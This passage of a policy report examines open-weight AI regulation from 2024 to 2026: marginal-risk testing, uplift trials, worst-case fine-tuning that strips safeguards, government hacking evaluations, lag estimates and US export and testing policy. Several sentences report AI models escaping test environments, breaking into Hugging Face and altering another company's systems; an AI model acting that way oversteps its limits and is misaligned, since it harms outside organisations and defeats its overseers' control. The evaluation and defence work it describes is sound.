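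A company that hosts a model can limit how long the model works on each request. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring and controlling deployed models and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial use, but that many lose their effectiveness when people run a model on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model has its best opportunity to address risks before publication. It could test the model with long reasoning, many attempts and some fine-tuning, since people who download it can use all of these.

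## 2024 to 2026: tests of the added risk from open weights

A compute threshold's failure to cover a capable open model matters only if releasing that model makes some harm easier to cause than it already was. NTIA based its 2024 recommendations on this marginal risk, for which there were few direct measurements at the time. Over the next two years, Meta, OpenAI and two government institutes ran tests relevant to it.

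### The marginal-risk test

In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test with six steps, adapted from the way security specialists analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
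4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. The first was using AI to find weaknesses in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix the weaknesses first, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

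The second was fake sexual images of real people. These existed long before open models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open image models let people with no editing skill make such images of specific individuals, and there were already documented victims. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and few good defences. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible.

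Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot be used to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

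The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. If the comparison includes every open model already in circulation, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose that each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous best. After ten releases:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

The attacker's chance is now 63% higher, although no single developer added much. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline for each comparison only goes up. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which covers their tests for OpenAI. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk, in case small increases bring open models to a dangerous level.

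California's SB 53 avoids the problem by leaving other AI models out of the comparison, but this may make a developer responsible for a danger that would exist even if it published nothing. Marginal risk better indicates what withholding one model would achieve, and absolute risk shows whether society needs better defences.

### Trials with people

Meta ran two trials for Llama 3. In the first, 62 Meta volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and the 405B model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Practice should have helped everyone in the second round, so the result is evidence against a large benefit from the model. A small benefit could still have been hidden if the second challenge was slightly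 harder.

The second trial concerned chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Control teams could use the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, scientific papers and software for calculations. Specialists scored the plans, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, either overall or for the 70B and 405B models separately. The Llama Team wrote that a preliminary study had confirmed the sample was large enough, but did not say how many teams took part.

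Producing a working weapon takes much more than a written plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet on tasks that together simulate producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

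The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

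The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It also shows why high test scores can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, yet few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could finish the work. But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It provides little evidence about trained scientists, and because it compared AI with the internet, it did not measure how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models.

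It also cannot show what later models would do, and open models have since overtaken the closed models of that summer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models in June 2025, scored about 147. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The index measures general ability rather than skill in biology, but a reassuring result from 2025 is weak support for releasing a model in late 2026.

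### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They argue that developers often report how frequently an open model refuses dangerous requests, but that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. No compute threshold required OpenAI to run the test. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold for systemic risk.

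The imagined attacker had technical skill, good equipment and millions of dollars for computing, but could not have built such a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers'. They compared the result with o3 and three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

One of the biology tests used 52 laboratory procedures, not available online, that scientists had written down from their own work. Twelve biologists with doctorates took the same test for comparison. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, although on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned version scored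 about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

Fine-tuning helped less with hacking. After training on 264 security puzzles, the model improved slightly on professional-level ones, but by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for faults, but would risk detection on a live system.

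OpenAI's internal safety group compared these results with the company's "High" level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

The test probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over its open rivals, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rivals too. It may also have understated what an attacker could achieve, since the training sets were small and the software tools simple. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Still, the method tests both whether the altered model is dangerous in itself and whether it is more dangerous than what people can already download. Meta's trials tested neither for a deliberately altered model.

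### Government tests of the 2026 models

By 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were testing open models themselves. Most of their published work concerned hacking, and most of the models it covered were Chinese.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software without mentioning a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI measured how readily and in how much detail it answered these questions, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much the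 model would help someone make a weapon.

In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real faults in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 faults.

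The institutes also use a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, and they estimate it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Two years earlier, in a simpler test, the Llama Team had Llama 3.1 405B attack a vulnerable machine 23 times, and it never got in.

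UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. They tested it on a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would be harder to attack. On the other hand, the institutes ran only a few tests.

Later evidence came closer to real attacks. Software makers often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This was done by researchers rather than criminals, but it weakens Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement about software weaknesses, because the attacker gets the information from the defender's own fix.

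The same models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

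### How far open models lag

The gap between open and closed models is easier to use when measured in time. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

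CAISI got a longer figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. It treats models like students taking an exam and estimates both how able each model is and how hard each task is. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times better odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times better odds on the same task. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's lag at about eight months, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose suggested about two.

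Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. CAISI included some tests that developers could not have seen, and open models tend to do worse on those. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI accepts that its figure may be too low for this reason and because some companies keep their best closed models private.

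AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technical beginner to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI's earlier tests, which covered models from January to September 2025, had found a lag of six to ten months.

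| Who measured it | Open models | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

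Lower prices narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models in practice. At advertised rates, a full-length run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although more attempts help only if the model can complete the hardest steps.

### What the lag means for a regulator

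AISI describes the lag before an open model catches up as time to prepare, much like NTIA's "policymaking runway". But AISI has defenders in mind as well as officials, since companies can use the time to repair weak systems.

In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models continued to lag by four to seven months, they would match these two between August and November. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether this would happen. A regulator should therefore treat the lag as a rough planning figure, especially since nobody can measure it for a new open model until that model exists.

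Officials have less time than the lag to decide about a release, because they need to finish before the developer publishes the weights. They can gain some time by testing closed models before those models go on sale.

Compute thresholds may also miss an open model that catches up with closed ones. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 148.2, close to the 150.0 it gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. It estimates 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If both estimates are right, the open model came close in under six months with about an eleventh of the compute, and only the closed model crossed the European threshold.

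### Safeguards for released weights

People can cheaply remove most of the safeguards that developers train into open-weight models, so researchers have looked for protections that are harder to undo. The most promising so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a model can't provide information it never learned, even after its refusal training is removed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing text related to biological threats from training data. They used a multi-stage automatic filter to remove the text, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained models on unfiltered data for comparison. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

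They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtering lasted more than ten times longer than the best of these. Filtering also suits open release because the protection is part of every copy, including those the developer cannot see.

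The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the request, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use them. A well-funded group could also train a model for longer than they did. Their models were much smaller than Kimi K3, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed.

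Filtering may also need to be thorough. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two scored about the same on biology tests, so halving the data had no clear effect.

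Hacking is harder to filter because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to be better at programming and also got a model that was very good at finding security faults. A developer could remove guides to writing malicious software, but removing everything that helps a model understand faulty code would make it useless for programming. Z.ai instead delayed publishing the weights, which gave defenders more time but put no lasting limit on the model.

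Some protections can work outside the model. Few people own enough chips to run the largest open models, so many use a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers and hosts could cooperate to watch for misuse, though that would not stop a criminal who rents ordinary servers and runs the model privately. For software, the surest protection is to fix the faults that models find. Browser makers could also deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them, which would make attacks like those on Firefox harder with any model, open or closed.

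## 2025 to 2026: US federal policy leaves open weights out of testing

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of very large AI models but exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration dropped that rule within months. In 2026 it set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and, according to unnamed sources, also left out open-weight models.

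### The January 2025 export rule

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on model weights. The new control covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. A developer could have published the weights of a model above that threshold without a licence, but might have needed one to send them privately to a foreign customer.

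This is consistent with US export law, which generally doesn't cover technology that is already public. The Bureau also wanted to protect national security without losing the economic and social benefits of AI, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Open models spread those benefits widely.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule also exempted closed models from licensing if they were trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, every closed model trained with less would have been exempt. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was too little to have this effect.

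The reasoning resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk, since guarding a closed model achieves little when foreigners can download an equally good open one. But the rule compared training compute, which can be a poor measure of ability, as DeepSeek-V3 had just shown. An inefficiently trained open model could have exempted much stronger closed models from the control. Companies could make the comparison themselves, ask the Bureau to classify their model, or rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

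The Bureau also claimed authority over some closed weights that foreign companies trained abroad. According to the National Law Review, weights above the threshold could fall under US law if a company had produced them with certain chips or computers that US export rules already covered. A foreign developer could have avoided this part of the rule too by publishing its weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That month, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule, so the control on weights had almost no practical effect.

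### From the AI Action Plan to Kimi K3

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-source and open-weight models but left each developer to decide how to release its models. Part of the reasoning was strategic, since American models may become the standard if businesses and researchers around the world build on them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that the US government sees "geostrategic value" in advanced open models, but complain that governments promoting them have done little about the risks.

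A year later, the open model that attracted the most attention was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end web programming, according to The Wire China. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K2.

K3's training compute depends on how many of those parameters are active and how much text Moonshot trained it on. Kimi K2 uses 3.2% of its parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share, it has about 90 billion active parameters, and the usual formula gives the results below. The first row assumes as much training text as Kimi K2 had, and the second assumes as much as in the largest example in the European Commission's guidelines.

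| Assumed training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 8.3 × 10^24 | Below (83%) | Below (8%) |
| 36 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Above (1.9 times) | Below (19%) |

On these assumptions, Kimi K3 could fall on either side of the European threshold but would be far below the American one. To reach 10^26 FLOP on 36 trillion tokens, it would need about 460 billion active parameters, a share of its total parameters five times as large as Kimi K2's. The January 2025 rule would therefore probably not have covered Kimi K3 even if Moonshot had kept the weights private.

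The release shook investors' confidence in the American lead and intensified an argument in Washington over how Moonshot had built the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips and improperly distilling American models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Moonshot also had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If these were as fast as the H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, Moonshot could have trained a very large model without any other chips, reaching 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in about five months.

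Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation theft and threatened sanctions. Some critics claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubted this because Fable 5 had been out only briefly and was offline for part of that time. He also rejected the word "theft" because American companies had trained their own models on other people's work. The timing is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older models.

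Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the dispute over open weights as one about trade. Some opponents argue that free models will destroy the profits that pay for the next advance. It replies that customers will keep paying for the best closed models if those are worth the price, and that if customers switch, this is ordinary competition. That answers the complaint about lost revenue but not the concern about misuse, since a model that is good value for customers can still help someone attack a bank.

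### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

That July, Nvidia organised an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", after reports that officials might restrict open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted it on X with about two dozen signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The list grew quickly. Lawfare counted more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* later put the total above 270.

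The signatories warned against "premature restrictions" that would reduce competition or push development overseas. They argued that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers, as well as among model developers. They also wrote that customers who hold a model's weights can control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. Many signatories had a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out servers for the same purpose.

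OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after reporters had noticed their absence. Anthropic did not sign. It had never released an open-weight model, and its business depends on selling access to its hosted ones. The company said it opposed a ban on open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models, and had suggested that Chinese models broke US rules. In June the company had told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign yet against Anthropic's models.

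Masnick thought Anthropic's opposition to a ban meant little, because the company wanted to prohibit what makes open models good. He has a point about distillation, which helps open developers catch up cheaply. But a safety review differs from a ban, and how far it restricts open models depends on what follows a bad result. If a bad result blocked the release, open developers would face the same problem as under SB 1047, because users could remove any safeguards the developers added.

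### The decision of 4 August

The order behind the testing programme, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, lets companies volunteer their most advanced models for government review. The administration moved faster on it after Anthropic warned in April that its Mythos model was very good at finding software faults, and again after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations.

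On 4 August, officials told American AI companies at a closed White House meeting that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed people cited by Bloomberg. The decision is hard to confirm because the administration had not published the testing framework and might never do so. Kommersant also reports the decision, presenting it as a victory for the letter's signatories, but gives no source.

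It is also unclear which models the decision exempts. Bloomberg describes an exemption for open-weight models in general, though its sources stressed models from Chinese rivals. Kommersant writes that the exemption covers all open models, including foreign ones. Meta could have volunteered Muse Spark Open for review under the programme when it published the model that October only if the exemption was limited to Chinese models.

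Under the exemption, open developers lose an agreed way to have officials test a model before publication. The programme was voluntary from the start, so the exemption lifted no legal duty. CAISI, the US testing body, can still examine open models on its own.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the framework had to be flexible. He thought formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Bessent had meanwhile proposed an independent regulator that would give AI companies a large say over safety reviews. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves.

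### Whether to test only closed models

One practical argument for the exemption is that an American testing programme cannot bind a developer in Beijing, least of all if it is voluntary. If only American companies took part, testing would delay their models but not Chinese ones. Just Security published an argument similar to Hedlin's, but about stricter measures, that shutting down American open-weight development would push other countries towards Chinese models. Another argument for the exemption is that testing closed models would give officials the early warning that NTIA wanted.

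Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against exempting open-weight models from review, though it agrees that banning them would be a terrible idea. It argues that open models, like closed ones, create foreseeable risks in ordinary use, so their developers should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

It is also uncertain how much warning closed models give of what open models will soon be able to do. According to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report adds that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing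 power can strip the safeguards from the open model.

The argument about China supports leaving out developers who would never volunteer, but it does little to justify turning away Meta or OpenAI, which could let officials test a model for a few weeks before publishing it. Officials can sometimes test Chinese models too, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. A voluntary offer to test any open model before release would require little of the government and would not oblige anyone to accept, but the most careless developers would decline.

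### What export controls can reach

The power to restrict a model depends heavily on who holds its weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order could not have withdrawn Kimi K3 a month later, because its users had their own copies.

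Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open models if the government applies them at the right points. The government could in principle require American developers to get a licence before publishing their weights. Just Security published the objection that such a rule would end open access, because developers would have to check who their users are, and would do nothing about misuse by Americans. The rule would also not apply to Chinese models.

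US policy targets Chinese models mainly through the supply of chips. The United States agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The total included 75,000 for Alibaba, nearly four times as many as Moonshot had access to under its agreement with Alibaba. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

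Chinese developers could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department addressed this in an interim rule on 16 November. A week later it added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

Such listings have a mixed record. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it released the model that the House committees compared with Mythos Preview. The listing may still have slowed the company or raised its costs, and nobody can know what it would have built with unlimited chips. But a shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to train efficiently.

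Controls on distillation would target another input, the answers that American models give. Companies can close suspicious accounts, and the government can sanction those behind them. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. Enforcement is difficult because these accounts may be hard to connect to the developer that benefits. Like limits on chips, these controls can only delay or weaken a future model.

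### China's proposed controls

China has the same legal problem with its own models. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The State Council, China's cabinet, had already called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence.

The Chinese government later proposed new export controls, which worried the foreign start-ups and research institutions that use Chinese models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, but not as a sign that it is about to do so. Chinese controls could stop a developer from publishing its next model, but foreign users would keep the current ones.

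The House committees also cite commercial pressure, since some newer Chinese licences require large business users to negotiate separate agreements. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has a similar term.

### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They wanted to know where American companies get Chinese models, how the developers trained them, and whether the companies have an affordable American alternative (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

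All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when companies buy access through a developer's service. The committees did not calculate the cost of running an open model on a company's own machines, which could narrow or widen the difference.

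In August, 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures may greatly understate use, because they miss companies that run models privately. The figures may also overstate it, because people who use OpenRouter are often looking for a cheaper model, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in the data.

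The two chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace than radios, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. But replacing a model doesn't require work on cell towers. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

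Uren finds the committees vague about what could go wrong inside a company that uses a Chinese model. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss hidden problems, which is true of any AI model. DoorDash told them it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the files before using them, precautions that would make sense for an American model too.

The committees' evidence of misuse by outsiders is more specific. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This suggests that criminals have begun to use open models in serious attacks, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed or whether the attacker would have failed with another one.

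The committees made 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. Smalley's (2026) *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* reports that the committees also propose an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. This would help buyers who don't know that an American product contains a Chinese model.

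Two of the committees' proposals go against the reported August decision or go beyond it. The first is for the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, which would bring open weights back into official testing, though probably after release. The second is a national initiative to build American open models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and government customers. Developers in the initiative would get lawful access to leading American models for training, in effect a form of distillation. Uren supports the plan but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight this access.

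### Bills before Congress

Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to find out what prevents companies from adopting American open models and to help remove those obstacles. The department would also have to assess foreign adversaries' models for risks to personal data, supply chains and national security, including the risk that they could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would publish the findings and compare the models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

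*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) explains that only US persons can develop and offer a qualified open model under the bill. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but nationality is a poor guide to danger. If Meta and Moonshot published equally capable models, a criminal could use either one, but the weapons assessment that Evans's office describes would cover only Moonshot's.

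A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, its latest reported step. It still needs votes in the full committee, the House and the Senate.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate the developers of the most advanced models. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's main duties applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill introduced in July sets duties according to what a model can do. As described,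 those duties do not depend on whether a developer publishes its weights.

The FRONTIER Act could also replace the California and New York laws on frontier models. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state rules on how developers build models. By November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Restrictions on chips had a better chance of passing in December. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to add them to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' House leaders. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Any bill not passed before January will have to start again in a new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so the two Republicans who led the investigation into Chinese models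 will lose their chairmanships.

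## Ways to treat open and semi-open models differently, compared on the same releases

Lawmakers can treat open-weight models like hosted ones, as California and New York do, or exempt some or all of them. Other proposals would control who receives the weights, or place the duties on companies instead of models.

### The same duties for every model

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press that developers should have to test a model and reduce its foreseeable risks whether or not they plan to publish its weights. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let the hosted version 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse the newer version from the same tests.

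Opponents say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that hosts its model can close accounts or refuse to offer fine-tuning. It would be better to test the open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. Developers of open and closed models would then have the same duty, but open models would have to pass a harder test.

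### An exemption for every downloadable model

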